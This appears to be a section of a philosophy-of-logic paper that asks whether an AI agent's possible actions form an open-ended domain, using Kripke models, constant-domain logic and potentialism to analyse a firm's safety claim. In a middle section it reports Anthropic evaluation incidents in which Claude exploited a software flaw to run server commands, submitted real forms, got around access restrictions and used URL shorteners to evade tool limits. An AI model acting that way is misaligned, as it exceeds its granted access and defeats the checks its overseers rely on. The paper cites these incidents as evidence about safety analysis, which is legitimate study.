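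The construction works even if the office agent has only two possible responses, 0 for reading a file and 1 for sending an email. Let g choose whichever response fₙ does not choose in situation n. This g is still missing from the list, although it only reads files and sends email.

"Total computable policy" therefore meets Shapiro and Wright's conditions if Π is the property that some program lists exactly these policies. A program can also generate the list with g added at the front. Two programs may list the same policies in different orders and so produce different versions of g. Defining g from the listing program with the smallest code number removes this ambiguity.

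Suppose that, as part of certification, a developer writes a program to generate for review every policy that is guaranteed to give an answer. If the program generates only such policies, the diagonal construction specifies one that it misses.

### Every policy already has a code

The most serious objection to treating agents as Dummett treated ordinals is that the new policy produced by diagonalisation already belonged to a definite domain. Every computable policy has a program, every program is a finite string, and the finite strings form a definite totality. Repeated diagonalisation must stop at some countable ordinal, for the same reason that the series of Gödel sentences does in Wright's example, so the policies, unlike the ordinals, cannot be extended without limit.

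We can also apply the construction to a list of all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. A program can generate this list, so we can define g as before. But now g's own program is on the list, say at position e. If g gave an answer in situation e, that answer would have to equal itself plus one, so g gives no answer there and the contradiction disappears. Every policy is on the list, but no program picks out the total ones. To someone who thinks that each program either always finishes or does not, the total policies are a definite collection that no program can list.

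The objection also covers tools. A script that the agent writes is a string. The agent did not write the payments system, but it operates the system by outputting strings, and it could have output the same strings before the firm connected the system. So if actions are strings, new tools add no actions.

### What a string does

But the text "pay invoice 12" did nothing until the firm connected the payments system, and now it moves money. The safety claim is about catastrophe, which depends on effects, so we should describe actions by their effects. If we do, the agent gains an action when its surroundings change, even if its possible outputs stay the same.

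The reply succeeds against anyone who treats a list of strings as a list of actions. A reviewer who certifies a string certifies it only for particular surroundings, and the certificate may no longer hold once the firm connects another system. A change in surroundings can also make a string safer. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the AI company Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations after its Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. In those evaluations, a request that would previously have reached a real website no longer does.

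But the objector can enlarge the domain by pairing every string with every possible state of the surroundings. If those states form a definite totality, so do the pairs. The question is then whether we can specify in advance everything about the surroundings that might matter. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) examines a version of this question for physical systems. Palessandro represents a large-scale description as a grouping of a system's exact states, where states in the same group count as the same. A system with four exact states has fifteen such groupings. Any system with finitely many states has finitely many groupings, so someone could in principle list them all. If the system is also deterministic, its history eventually repeats, and a long enough search will show whether a given distinction ever becomes relevant. Palessandro adds that such a search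 may be hopeless in practice.

When there are infinitely many exact states, no procedure can list every way of grouping them. Palessandro does not rely on this, because most groupings have no physical meaning. He considers only the groupings needed to predict a chosen quantity over a fixed number of steps. For the firm, this quantity could be whether the client records still exist. The age of the last backup doesn't affect the prediction while the agent can only read files, but it does once the agent can delete them.

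Palessandro then builds two infinite systems with the same states, the same quantity to predict and the same complete list of candidate distinctions. In one, the relevant distinctions never stop changing, but they follow a pattern that we can state in advance. The other works like a general-purpose computer, and each distinction becomes relevant exactly when a corresponding computation halts, so no algorithm can decide for every distinction on the list whether it will ever matter. Changing surroundings can therefore make the future unpredictable in a very strong sense without adding anything to a domain that was complete from the start.

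The reply is stronger if kinds of act depend on people's concepts. Nobody in 1950 could have put "phishing" on a list of dangerous actions. Dummett's assumption that a domain is no more determinate than our conception of it is more plausible for kinds of act than for strings, since people decide what counts as one kind of act and what counts as two. But this is of limited help with the firm's safety claim, because the firm needs to know whether its client records will survive, whatever names people later invent for the ways of destroying them.

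### Uses of an engine block

A bolder argument for open-endedness starts from physical objects. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) claim that nobody can list the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it also opens paint cans, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or something to crack coconuts on. They argue that we cannot deduce these uses from one another, because each depends on different properties of the object and on the user's goals. For example, we cannot deduce that an engine block's corners will break a coconut from the fact that its weight makes it a good paperweight.

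They then argue that algorithms cannot discover new uses. In their view, an algorithm can only recombine the categories its designers gave it, whereas organisms can find new ones. If this were right, it would count against applying Dummett's argument to AI agents, because an agent that could only recombine predefined elements would have a large but not open-ended domain of actions.

This second claim is hard to reconcile with what models now do. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects. Prompting the model to list objects, parts, properties and possible uses helped organise its reasoning, but models could still propose plausible uses without checking that the chosen part had the necessary properties. Poor checking is a different weakness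 from being unable to propose new uses, and a result from such a small model is weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

Roli and colleagues reply that a program could work out that an engine block can crack a coconut if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners and that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them. But they say this would not be a discovery, because the use was already implicit in what the program knew. They say the same of machine learning, arguing that the training set-up implicitly fixes the categories. By this standard, it is hard to see how an algorithm could count as discovering any use. It is also unclear why a person who cracks a coconut by applying the same general knowledge should be credited with a discovery.

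The first claim, that nobody can list the uses, is more plausible, but it does not establish indefinite extensibility. Roli and colleagues say that the uses may not be infinite. If they are finite, they cannot be indefinitely extensible, however hard they are to foresee. Near the end of the paper, they compare their position with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, since we can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed. But they give no method for constructing the missing use from a list of uses. Gödel did give a method for constructing the missing sentence from the system, and that is the feature of his proof that matters most for Dummett.

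Weaver explains that this gap is difficult to close because, even if every set of instances leaves something out, there may be no general principle for finding what it leaves out. Intuitionistic logic adds a further difficulty, since proving that not all instances belong to a given set does not automatically supply one outside it. Someone who argues for intuitionistic logic on the grounds that uses cannot be listed therefore cannot go from "no list is complete" to "for every list, there is a use that it omits", as classical logic would allow.

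*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024), another paper in the same line of work, makes the much stronger claim that set theory cannot apply to the evolution of living things. Its argument relies on the axiom of extensionality, under which sets with the same members are equal. But the axiom does not require that anyone can list the members. No program can list all and only the total computable policies, yet mathematicians still treat them as a set.

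Kauffman's wider theory may count against the conclusion Dummett needs. Kauffman describes evolution as moving into an "adjacent possible", the things that could become actual given the present state of the world. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, argues that this tacitly commits Kauffman to modal realism, roughly the view that unrealised possibilities are real. If possible uses already exist before anyone finds them, they look more like an unknown domain than an unfinished one.

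### Actions that Anthropic did not intend

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides some of the best evidence that agents go beyond what their developers planned. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, or used URL shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

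Claude's use of URL shorteners is a good example of what Roli and colleagues thought algorithms could not do. People built these services to shorten web addresses, and Claude used them to get past a restriction. The server case shows another kind of growth, in which an agent that can run commands on a server gained a whole set of further actions without a developer connecting anything.

A developer's list of what each tool is for would probably have left out all of these actions, but that is far from showing that nobody could have listed them. Security engineers have long known that a shortened address can hide its destination from a filter, so a more thorough reviewer might have foreseen that action. In each case, Claude also acted by outputting strings that it could always have output. The incidents are strong evidence that the people who run current agents know only some of the actions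 those agents can take, and that the known part keeps growing, but they do not show that the actions extend beyond every definite totality.

An engineer who accepts ordinary infinite sets and thinks the world has a definite range of possible states can therefore resist Dummett's conclusion for all four ways of counting actions. A reviewer at the firm is in a weaker position, because the reviewer can check only a finite list of actions. Unless something limits the agent's outputs or its surroundings, there may always be an action that is not on the list. In that case, the reviewer needs a rule that also covers unlisted actions, such as the restriction that protects the backups, to establish that no action causes catastrophe.

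## Kripke models of agents that acquire new actions

A reviewer can examine the actions the office agent has today, but the safety claim also covers actions it may gain next month. In 1965 the logician Saul Kripke published a kind of model that can represent this. It consists of stages, each with its own objects and facts, and later stages may add objects. Kripke designed these models for intuitionistic logic in general, but with a few assumptions they also fit an agent that acquires actions.

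### Stages, domains and facts

A Kripke model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, has four parts:

1. A set of stages. For an agent, a stage is a point in its development.
2. An order on the stages. The agent can go from a stage to any later one. There may be two stages that it can reach from the present, neither of which leads to the other.
3. A domain for each stage, containing at least one object. Here the objects are the actions that the agent has by then. A later domain contains everything in an earlier one, and perhaps more.
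4. The basic facts at each stage, such as C(a), "action a causes catastrophe". A basic fact that holds at one stage also holds at every later stage.

The table shows when a compound statement holds at a stage k. "From k on" means at k and at every later stage. In the examples, the firm may connect the agent to its calendar or to a storage console, which controls the client records and their backups.

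| Statement | When it holds at k | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A and B both hold at k | "the calendar and the console are connected": both connections are in place at k |
| A ∨ B | A holds at k or B holds at k | "the calendar or the console is connected": one connection is in place at k, and a plan to make one next month is not enough |
| A → B | at every stage from k on where A holds, B holds | "if the console is connected, the agent can delete backups": this is so at every stage from k on that has the console |
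| ¬A | A holds at no stage from k on | ¬C(a): action a does not cause catastrophe at k or at any later stage |
| ∀xA(x) | at every stage from k on, A holds of every action in that stage's domain | ∀x¬C(x): no action that the agent has at k, or could gain later, causes catastrophe |
| ∃xA(x) | A holds at k of some action in k's domain | ∃xC(x): the agent already has a catastrophic action at k |

The clauses for "if", "not" and "all" depend on later stages. So ¬C(a) holds at k only if C(a) is not a fact at k or at any later stage, and ∀x¬C(x) can fail at k because of an action that the agent does not have yet. The clause for "some" depends only on k, whereas in van Atten's account of Brouwer's growing species, a suitable member at any stage is enough. Under these clauses, a compound statement that holds at one stage holds at every later stage, as basic facts do.

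The logician Johan van Benthem notes in *The Information in Intuitionistic Logic* (2008) that the standard texts say little about what the stages stand for. Informally, they are stages of an investigation, and the facts at each stage are the ones the investigator has verified by then. Van Benthem has some sympathy with the criticism that, on this reading, ¬A holds at a stage with nothing after it simply because nobody has verified A, which is not the same as finding A false. The models below avoid this problem by letting C(a) record what action a does, whether or not anyone has noticed.

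Kripke proved that a sentence is provable in intuitionistic logic exactly when it holds at every stage of every such model. So a sentence that fails at one stage of one model has no intuitionistic proof.

### An agent that gains one dangerous action

The first model has two stages, June and July. In June the agent has one action, a, which sends an email. In July the firm connects the storage console, and the agent gains a second action, b, which erases the client records and all their backups. The only basic fact is C(b), which holds in July.

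In June:

- ¬C(a) holds, because C(a) holds in neither month.
- ∀x¬C(x) fails, because the agent has b in July and C(b) holds then.
- ¬∀x¬C(x) holds, because ∀x¬C(x) fails in both months.
- ∃xC(x) fails, because the agent has only a.

The firm can therefore correctly deny the safety claim in June, even though its agent has no catastrophic action yet, so quantifier duality fails in this model. Excluded middle also fails in June for "some action causes catastrophe". ∃xC(x) does not hold yet, and ¬∃xC(x) does not hold because ∃xC(x) holds in July. Excluded middle still holds for the safety claim, because the claim's negation holds.

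In June nobody may use a name for b, because b is not yet in the domain. Richard Routley found in *An Inadequacy in Kripke-Semantics for Intuitionistic Quantificational Logic* (1978) that Kripke's original presentation broke down without this restriction. Suppose that a reviewer certifies a in July and that nobody ever certifies b. If the name b were allowed in June, ¬S(b) would hold then, because S(b) holds in neither month. But ∃x¬S(x) would fail in June, because the only action in the domain is a, which is certified in July. We could then no longer infer "something is not certified" from "b is not certified", although this inference is valid in intuitionistic logic. Limiting names to actions already in the domain solves the problem, but Routley found this solution hardly satisfactory, because intuitionists may want to use names that they introduce later. A firm may likewise want to use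 a name for a tool that it has not bought yet.

### A fork in the agent's development

Excluded middle fails for the safety claim when some of the agent's possible developments make the claim true and others make it false. In the second model, the agent starts at the root with only action a. The firm then connects either the storage console, which adds the catastrophic action b, or the calendar, which adds a harmless action c, "create an appointment". Both branches end there.

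| Statement | Root: a | Storage branch: a, b | Calendar branch: a, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x(C(x) ∨ ¬C(x)) | holds | holds | holds |
| ∃xC(x) | fails | holds | fails |
| ∀x¬C(x) | fails | fails | holds |
| ¬∀x¬C(x) | fails | holds | fails |
| ∀x¬C(x) ∨ ¬∀x¬C(x) | fails | holds | holds |

The reasoning for the root goes as follows:

1. Every action is decided on arrival. C(a) holds nowhere, so ¬C(a) holds from the root on. When b arrives, C(b) holds. When c arrives, ¬C(c) holds, because the calendar branch has no later stage. So ∀x(C(x) ∨ ¬C(x)) holds at the root.
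2. The safety claim ∀x¬C(x) fails at the root, because the agent could still gain b.
3. Its negation ¬∀x¬C(x) also fails at the root, because the safety claim holds in the calendar branch, where the agent has only a and c.
4. An "or" statement needs one of its halves to hold at the same stage. Neither does, so excluded middle for the safety claim fails at the root.

This proves that intuitionistic logic does not allow us to infer "the safety claim is true or false" from "each action is catastrophic or not".

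Someone who thinks there is already a fact about which tool the firm will connect can object to step 4. If the firm will in fact connect the calendar, the agent will never have a catastrophic action, and the safety claim seems to be true already. Van Benthem describes a temporal logic that suits this view, in which we evaluate a statement at a stage and along one complete history. At the root, the safety claim is true along the calendar history and false along the storage history, and excluded middle holds along both. The objection shows that "holds at the root" in a Kripke model is stronger than "will turn out to be true". It means that what has happened so far guarantees the claim is true, however the agent develops. This seems to be the right notion for a safety argument that the firm has to give before it chooses the next tool.

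### The same facts with a fixed domain

We can check whether the growth of the domain is responsible by keeping the domain fixed. Suppose every stage has the same domain D, and C(x) ∨ ¬C(x) holds for every member of D from the start. Let k be any stage.

1. If C(d) holds at k for some d in D, then ∃xC(x) holds at k.
2. If there is no such d, then ¬C(d) holds at k for every d in D, because C is decided.
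3. In that case ¬C(d) also holds at every later stage, and later stages contain no other actions. So ∀x¬C(x) holds at k.

Therefore ∃xC(x) ∨ ∀x¬C(x) holds at every stage. Excluded middle for the safety claim follows, because ∃xC(x) implies ¬∀x¬C(x).

If the fork had a fixed domain, the agent would have a, b and c from the start, and C(b) would be decided at the root. If C(b) held there, the agent would have a catastrophic action in both branches. If ¬C(b) held there, b could not turn out to be catastrophic in the storage branch. In both cases the safety claim would be settled at the root, so in the original fork the growth of the domain alone causes the failure.

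The proof works only if C is decided and the domain is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-stage model in which both domains contain only the object 0, and P(0) becomes a fact only at the later stage. At the earlier stage neither P(0) nor ¬P(0) holds, so excluded middle fails even though the domain does not grow.

Steps 1 and 2 also use classical reasoning about the model itself, since they assume that D either has a catastrophic member or does not. Someone could in principle check this if D is finite, but Brouwer would not grant it for an infinite D, just as he would not grant that Goldbach's conjecture either has a counterexample or has none. The fixed-domain result therefore will not persuade anyone who equates truth with proof, but it matters for people whose only objection to classical logic is that the list of actions keeps growing. If they treat actions as strings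 over a fixed alphabet, the domain is fixed, and if each string is also determinately catastrophic or not, they have to accept that either some string is catastrophic or none is.

### The logic of constant domains

Models in which every stage has the same domain have a logic of their own, which is stronger than intuitionistic logic and weaker than classical logic. Its history is in *Failure of interpolation in the intuitionistic logic of constant domains* (Mints, Olkhovikov and Urquhart, 2012). Andrzej Grzegorczyk proposed the models in 1964, independently of Kripke. Sabine Görnemann later proved that a single axiom scheme, added to intuitionistic logic, gives exactly the logic of these models, and D. Klemke and Dov Gabbay found proofs of their own. The scheme is

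∀x(A ∨ B(x)) → (A ∨ ∀xB(x))

where A does not mention x. Mints and colleagues describe Grzegorczyk's models as having a "static ontology" and Kripke's as having an expanding one.

The fixed-domain result follows from this axiom. If C is decided, then for every x, either C(x) or ¬C(x) holds. Since C(x) implies ∃yC(y), it follows that ∀x(∃yC(y) ∨ ¬C(x)). The axiom then gives ∃yC(y) ∨ ∀x¬C(x).

The June and July model shows how the axiom fails when the domain grows. Let A be "the storage console is connected", and let B(x) be ¬C(x). In June, the premise ∀x(A ∨ ¬C(x)) holds, because ¬C(a) holds in both months and the console is connected by the time b arrives. The conclusion fails in June, because the console is not yet connected and b makes ∀x¬C(x) false. A firm could make this mistake in practice if it accepted that every action is harmless unless the console is connected, observed that the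 console is not connected today, and concluded that no action will ever cause catastrophe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an arithmetical case in which the same inference fails. Let G(x) mean that the number x encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in intuitionistic arithmetic. A program can check any given x, so intuitionistic arithmetic proves ∀x(∃yG(y) ∨ ¬G(x)). To prove ∃yG(y) ∨ ∀x¬G(x), it would have to prove one side, as it must for any "or" statement. A proof of ∃yG(y) would yield a proof of 0 = 1, which is impossible if the system is consistent. A proof of ∀x¬G(x) would establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

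*What Kinds of Connectives Cause the Difference* (Matsuda and Takagi, 2022) restates the known result that the logics of fixed and growing domains agree on every inference that uses only "and", "if", "not", "all" and "some", so the difference between them depends on "or". The paper's own theorem traces the difference to a property that "or" lacks. A connective cannot separate the two logics if, whenever it gives a true statement in two cases, it also gives one in the case where only the parts true in both are true. "A or B" is true when only A is true and when only B is true, but no part is true in both cases, and "A or B" is false when neither part is true. The countermodel relies on this failure, since A ∨ ¬C(x) is true of a because of ¬C(a) and true of b because of A.

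The safety claim does not contain "or". So if a firm derives it from premises without "or", using the rules for a fixed domain, the claim also follows from those premises when the domain grows. The firm has to be careful when its argument splits into cases, for example when it assumes that each action is either catastrophic or not.

Constant-domain logic also lacks a useful property of classical and intuitionistic logic. In those logics, if one statement implies another, some intermediate statement follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only vocabulary that the two share. Such a statement could connect one team's work on the agent with another team's work on the backups. Mints and colleagues constructed an implication in constant-domain logic that has no such intermediate statement, which refuted two published proofs that one always exists.

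### Decision processes with unawareness

In computer science, *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models an agent that discovers actions. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choices that consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In the extended model, the decision maker knows only some of its actions, and at any time it can perform only those and a special "explore" action that may reveal a new one. The chance of a discovery depends on how many actions remain undiscovered and how many attempts have already failed.

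The process translates easily into a Kripke model. Each stage is a point in the process, and its domain contains the actions the decision maker is aware of by then. Later domains also include any actions discovered since. We can let C(x) mean that action x may lead to a state where the client records are gone. Halpern and colleagues allow different actions in different states, so a decision maker can lose the use of an action by moving to another state. To keep the domain from shrinking, we have to include every action the decision maker knows for any state.

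The underlying set of actions is finite and never changes. If the process contains both catastrophic b and harmless c, an agent that discovers c first can still discover b later. As long as discovering b remains possible, ¬∀x¬C(x) holds from the start. A single process of this kind therefore does not produce the fork, which appears when the firm does not know which process its agent is in. Halpern and colleagues call a process compatible with the decision maker's knowledge if it agrees with everything the decision maker knows. One compatible process may contain b and another c, and each gives a branch.

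The Kripke model leaves out probability. In one example from the paper, the agent knows that exactly one action remains undiscovered, and the chance of finding it on attempt t, if all earlier attempts have failed, is 1/(t+1)². The probability that the first t attempts all fail is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which is always above 1/2. If the undiscovered action is b, ¬∀x¬C(x) holds from the start, yet after any given number of attempts the agent will probably not have found b. More generally, if no single attempt is certain to succeed and the chances for all attempts add up to a finite number, the action has a positive probability of never being found. If they add up to infinity, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. This happens in random search through a finite, well-understood space, where the chance is the same at each attempt.

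In another example, a firm searches for undiscovered actions, and its chance of finding one on attempt t is 1/(t+j), where j is the number that remain. If the firm knows that at most ten remain, then 190 failures in a row have a probability of at most 5 per cent unless there is nothing left to find. Without such a limit, no number of failures is enough to conclude that nothing is left. If 9,000 actions were undiscovered, the first 1,000 attempts would all fail with a probability of 90 per cent. The example assumes that discoveries become less likely when there is more to discover, which Halpern and colleagues call strange and exclude from their main results. It is more useful as a warning about unknown limits than as a description of real testing.

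### Revoked permissions and changing dangers

Both kinds of model assume that the agent keeps the actions it gains. This suits mathematics, because forming a set does not use up its members or the operation of forming sets. Øystein Linnebo therefore writes in *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors* (2026) that the licence to generate a mathematical object "is never revoked". But firms do revoke permissions, as Anthropic did when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

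One repair is to keep actions in the domain after the agent loses them. The domain then never shrinks, but the safety claim becomes too demanding. If the firm disconnects the storage console before anyone uses it, b stays in the domain and the safety claim remains false, even though the agent can no longer erase anything. We could add a predicate for "still available", but it would not persist, so it could not be a basic fact in a Kripke model. Van Benthem's preferred modal language, which keeps classical "not" and "or" and adds operators for later stages, can express claims that stop being true. A firm that relies on revoking permissions may need such a language.

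An action's dangers can also change. Saving a script in a shared folder is harmless until the firm installs a scheduler that runs every script in the folder. A Kripke model can represent this, because C(x) may become a fact after x has arrived. But ¬C(x) then fails at the earlier stage, so x is not decided on arrival, and the fixed-domain result no longer applies. Kripke models cannot represent the opposite change, in which a catastrophic action becomes harmless because, for example, the firm starts keeping backups that the agent cannot reach. C(x) would have to stop being a fact, but facts in a Kripke model persist at all later stages.

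We can avoid both problems by making the surroundings part of the action. "Save a script where a scheduler runs it" is then a new action, which the agent gains when the firm installs the scheduler. The facts about the old action stay the same. This restores persistence but makes the domain grow more often.

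## When a growing domain still permits classical logic

In the June and July model, the firm can deny the safety claim in June while "some action causes catastrophe" is still false, because the Kripke clause for "some" covers only the actions the agent already has. Someone who expects the agent to keep gaining actions might use "some" in a broader sense, to mean that the agent has such an action or could gain one. Linnebo and Shapiro show that on this broader reading, classical logic can still hold for a domain that grows forever.

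They also point out that Dummett's conclusion fits badly with history. From Aristotle to Gauss, nearly all major mathematicians and philosophers rejected completed infinities and accepted only processes that can always go further, but did not question excluded middle. If incomplete domains require intuitionistic logic, these thinkers all made a logical mistake.

*Potentialism* is the view that the objects in question are generated successively, in a process that cannot be completed. Linnebo and Shapiro express it with two modal operators. ◇ means "the process could go on so that", and □ means "however the process goes on". Aristotle's view of the natural numbers then has two parts:

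□∀m◇∃n(n is the successor of m)

¬◇∀m∃n(n is the successor of m)

The first formula means that we could generate a successor for any number we reach. The second means that we never reach a stage where every number already has a successor. Similarly, an office agent with unlimited storage could always write a script longer than any it has, but it could never have written every possible script.

### Liberal and strict potentialism

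Potentialists agree that the objects come in stages, but they disagree about what truths can depend on. *Liberal* potentialists let truths depend on the whole process, even though nobody can complete it. They think that twelve consecutive 5s either will or will not turn up somewhere in the decimal expansion of π, because a fixed rule determines every digit. *Strict* potentialists require some stage of the process to settle each truth. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the stage that contains the first counterexample settles it, but if it is true, it is much harder to see which stage could settle it, because no stage contains all the numbers.

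In the firm's case, a liberal potentialist thinks there is a fact about whether the agent could ever become able to take a catastrophic action, even though no stage contains every action. A strict potentialist thinks there is such a fact only if something at a particular stage settles it.

### Possibly some, necessarily all

Ordinary statements about numbers or actions contain no modal operators, so Linnebo and Shapiro translate them into modal ones by replacing "some" with "possibly some" and "all" with "necessarily all". "And", "or", "not" and "if" stay the same.

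| Ordinary statement | Translation | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| ∃xC(x) | ◇∃xC(x) | the agent has a catastrophic action or could gain one |
| ∀x¬C(x) | □∀x¬C(x) | however the agent develops, it never has a catastrophic action |
| ∀x∃yL(y,x), where L(y,x) is "script y is longer than script x" | □∀x◇∃yL(y,x) | whatever scripts the agent has at any stage, it could go on to write a longer one |

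Gödel's older translation of intuitionistic logic into modal logic leaves "some" unchanged. Under that translation, the last statement would require any stage with one script to already contain infinitely many longer ones, which potentialists deny.

The new translation restores quantifier duality if the modal language uses classical logic. If not every development leaves the agent without catastrophic actions, then some development gives it one, so ¬□∀x¬C(x) implies ◇∃xC(x). In the June and July model, "some action causes catastrophe" is already true in June, because the agent could gain the action that erases the records and backups.

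The logics therefore differ partly in what "some" means. The narrow reading is more useful to the firm because it implies that a catastrophic action exists now, which the firm can look for and block. On the wide reading, the firm may know only that some future purchase would create one.

### The mirroring theorem

Linnebo and Shapiro's main result, the *mirroring theorem*, connects ordinary arguments with their translations. A conclusion follows from some premises in classical first-order logic exactly when the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises in the modal system. "First-order" means that the statements generalise over objects, such as actions, and not over collections or properties of them. The theorem has three conditions:

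1. The modal logic is S4.2. This contains the weaker logic S4, which fits any growth in which each stage counts as an extension of itself and an extension of an extension is also an extension. S4.2 adds the axiom ◇□φ → □◇φ: if some development would make φ permanently true, then φ remains possible however things develop. The axiom holds when growth is *convergent*, meaning that any two ways of extending a stage can be extended further to a common stage.
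2. The basic predicates are *stable*. If C(b) is true of an action b at one stage, it stays true, and if it is false, it stays false. Making the surroundings part of the action, so that "save a script where a scheduler runs it" is an action of its own, helps to meet this condition.
3. The modal language itself obeys classical logic.

When these conditions hold, we can drop the modal operators and reason classically about the growing domain, as we would about a fixed one. Growth alone is therefore no reason to abandon classical first-order logic, and Dummett needs a further premise to get from an unfinished domain to intuitionistic logic.

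Dummett's supporters will object to the third condition, which assumes determinate facts about a process that nobody can complete. Linnebo and Shapiro prove in a second theorem that if we keep the translation and S4.2 but use intuitionistic logic in the modal language, the logic of the ordinary statements is intuitionistic too. (Their version of this theorem also requires every basic statement to be decided.) In both theorems, the ordinary statements have the same logic as the modal language, so the translation cannot settle the dispute. Someone who wants intuitionistic logic needs a reason to adopt it for the modal statements, and strict potentialism is meant to provide one.

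### What could settle a universal truth in advance

Strict potentialists have to explain how a stage can settle a statement about objects that do not exist yet. Linnebo and Shapiro draw on Weyl for their answer because they want to avoid the traditional intuitionist one, that such a statement becomes true when someone proves it.

In 1921 Weyl asked whether any natural number has some property P that we can check for each number. He thought that only finding such a number could justify answering "yes", and only an insight that lacking P lies in the essence of number could justify answering "no". He added, "Even for God no other ground for decision is available." Linnebo and Shapiro read Weyl as saying that even a being that knew every fact could not know the result of checking all the numbers, because there is no such result.

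Some everyday generalisations also seem to be true independently of their instances. Every red object is coloured because of what it is to be red, and every atom of gold has 79 protons because of what gold is. Similarly, Linnebo and Shapiro treat the claim that different numbers have different successors as a constraint on generating numbers. The constraint applies before anyone generates any particular number.

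A stage can therefore settle "some number has P" by containing a number that has P, or settle "no number has P" through a constraint that rules such numbers out. Nothing guarantees that either will happen, so strict potentialists cannot assume excluded middle. Linnebo and Shapiro support this with realizability, a computational model of arithmetic in which intuitionistic arithmetic is sound but classical arithmetic is not. Their argument for intuitionistic logic does not require anyone to know or prove the constraints.

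For an AI agent, the counterpart of an essence is a constraint on how any action can be produced or executed. The restricted account that protects the backups is a good candidate. An administrator can change an account, though, which is not true of the essence of number. If the agent could later obtain a different account, the present rule settles only the weaker claim that no action *under this account* causes catastrophe. To settle the safety claim itself, the constraint must cover every route by which the agent could act and hold at every later stage.

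Linnebo and Shapiro report in a note Rumfitt's objection to the strict view. He argues that if a pattern of digits never occurs in π, its absence is due to the rule for expanding π together with the axioms for the natural numbers. One of Weyl's two grounds would then always be available, and excluded middle would be safe.

This is plausible for π, where a rule fixes every digit, but less so for an agent, because no rule fixes which tools vendors will invent or the firm will buy. Perhaps none of the possible tools would give the agent a catastrophic action, but for a different reason in each case. A liberal potentialist would still call the safety claim true, and many engineers would agree. But a coincidence across endlessly many possible tools gives the firm nothing to cite in a safety argument, so in practice it has to look for the kind of constraint that strict potentialists demand.

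### Whether an agent's growth converges

Mathematical growth converges because generating one object uses nothing up. If we can bisect either of two lines, we can bisect one now and the other later. Linnebo and Shapiro contrast this with a cook who has enough flour and eggs to bake bread or a cake, but not both, so that baking one permanently rules out the other.

An agent's set of available actions can grow in either way. If the firm can connect its calendar and its storage console independently, it can connect them in either order and reach a stage with both. But there may be no such stage if the budget covers only one of them, or if the agent deletes the only copy of data that another tool needs. Keeping lost actions in the domain handles revoked permissions but not these cases, because the agent never had the missing action on that branch.

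Security policies can create such branches on purpose. Suppose a new agent can neither read client files nor send email outside the firm. The firm may give it either ability, but giving it one permanently rules out the other. Consider this inference:

1. Some action reads client files.
2. Some action sends email outside the firm.
3. So there are two actions, one of which reads client files and the other of which sends email outside the firm.

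(Assume that no single action does both.) In classical logic, 3 follows from 1 and 2. But under the potentialist translation, 1 and 2 are true at the start and 3 is false, because the agent could gain either action but can never have both. Linnebo and Shapiro use a similar three-stage model to show that the mirroring theorem needs convergence. A reviewer who dropped the modal operators here would report a leak that the policy makes impossible.

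Excluded middle still holds in this example because the modal language is classical, but persistence fails. "Some action sends email outside the firm" is true at the start, when the agent could still gain such an action, and becomes false once the firm has chosen the file reader.

### Excluded middle for the safety claim

Convergence also makes a difference in ordinary Kripke models, where "some" covers only actions the agent already has. In every convergent model, the following holds at every stage:

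¬∃xC(x) ∨ ¬¬∃xC(x)

To see why, take any stage k.

1. If ¬∃xC(x) holds at k, the "or" statement holds there too.
2. If it does not, then at some stage m from k on, the agent has a catastrophic action b.
3. Take any stage n from k on. By convergence, n and m have a common later stage p.
4. The agent still has b at p, and C(b) still holds, so ∃xC(x) holds at p.
5. Therefore ¬∃xC(x) does not hold at n. Since n could be any stage from k on, ¬¬∃xC(x) holds at k.

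The safety claim ∀x¬C(x) is equivalent to ¬∃xC(x), so at every stage of a convergent model, either the safety claim or its negation holds. The proof uses classical reasoning about the model, as in the earlier result about fixed domains, because it assumes that ¬∃xC(x) either holds at k or does not. But this result allows the domain to grow and does not require C to be decided.

The forked model, in which the firm connects either the storage console or the calendar, is not convergent, because its two branches never meet again. Excluded middle for the safety claim fails at the model's root because the domain grows and the branches stay separate, and it would hold there if either feature were removed.

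Quantifier duality can fail even when growth converges. It fails in the June and July model, whose stages lie on a single line and so converge. The logic of convergent models therefore lies strictly between intuitionistic and classical logic. Linnebo and Shapiro note that Gödel's older translation gives an intermediate logic of the same kind when the modal logic is S4.2.

¬¬∃xC(x) means that whatever happens, the agent could still reach a stage with a catastrophic action, not that it will reach one. If the firm can connect the storage console in any month, the formula is true even if the firm never does.

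### Hamkins on convergence

In *The Modal Logic of Arithmetic Potentialism and the Universal Algorithm* (2018), the logician Joel David Hamkins argues that convergent potentialism is "implicitly actualist", meaning that it hardly differs from accepting the completed domain. His argument relies on a theorem in Hamkins and Linnebo (2017), *The Modal Logic of Set-Theoretic Potentialism and the Potentialist Maximality Principles*. If all the stages agree on the basic facts, and any stage can grow to include any object found at another stage, then we can combine all the stages into one *limit model*. An ordinary statement is true in the limit model exactly when its potentialist translation is true at the individual stages.

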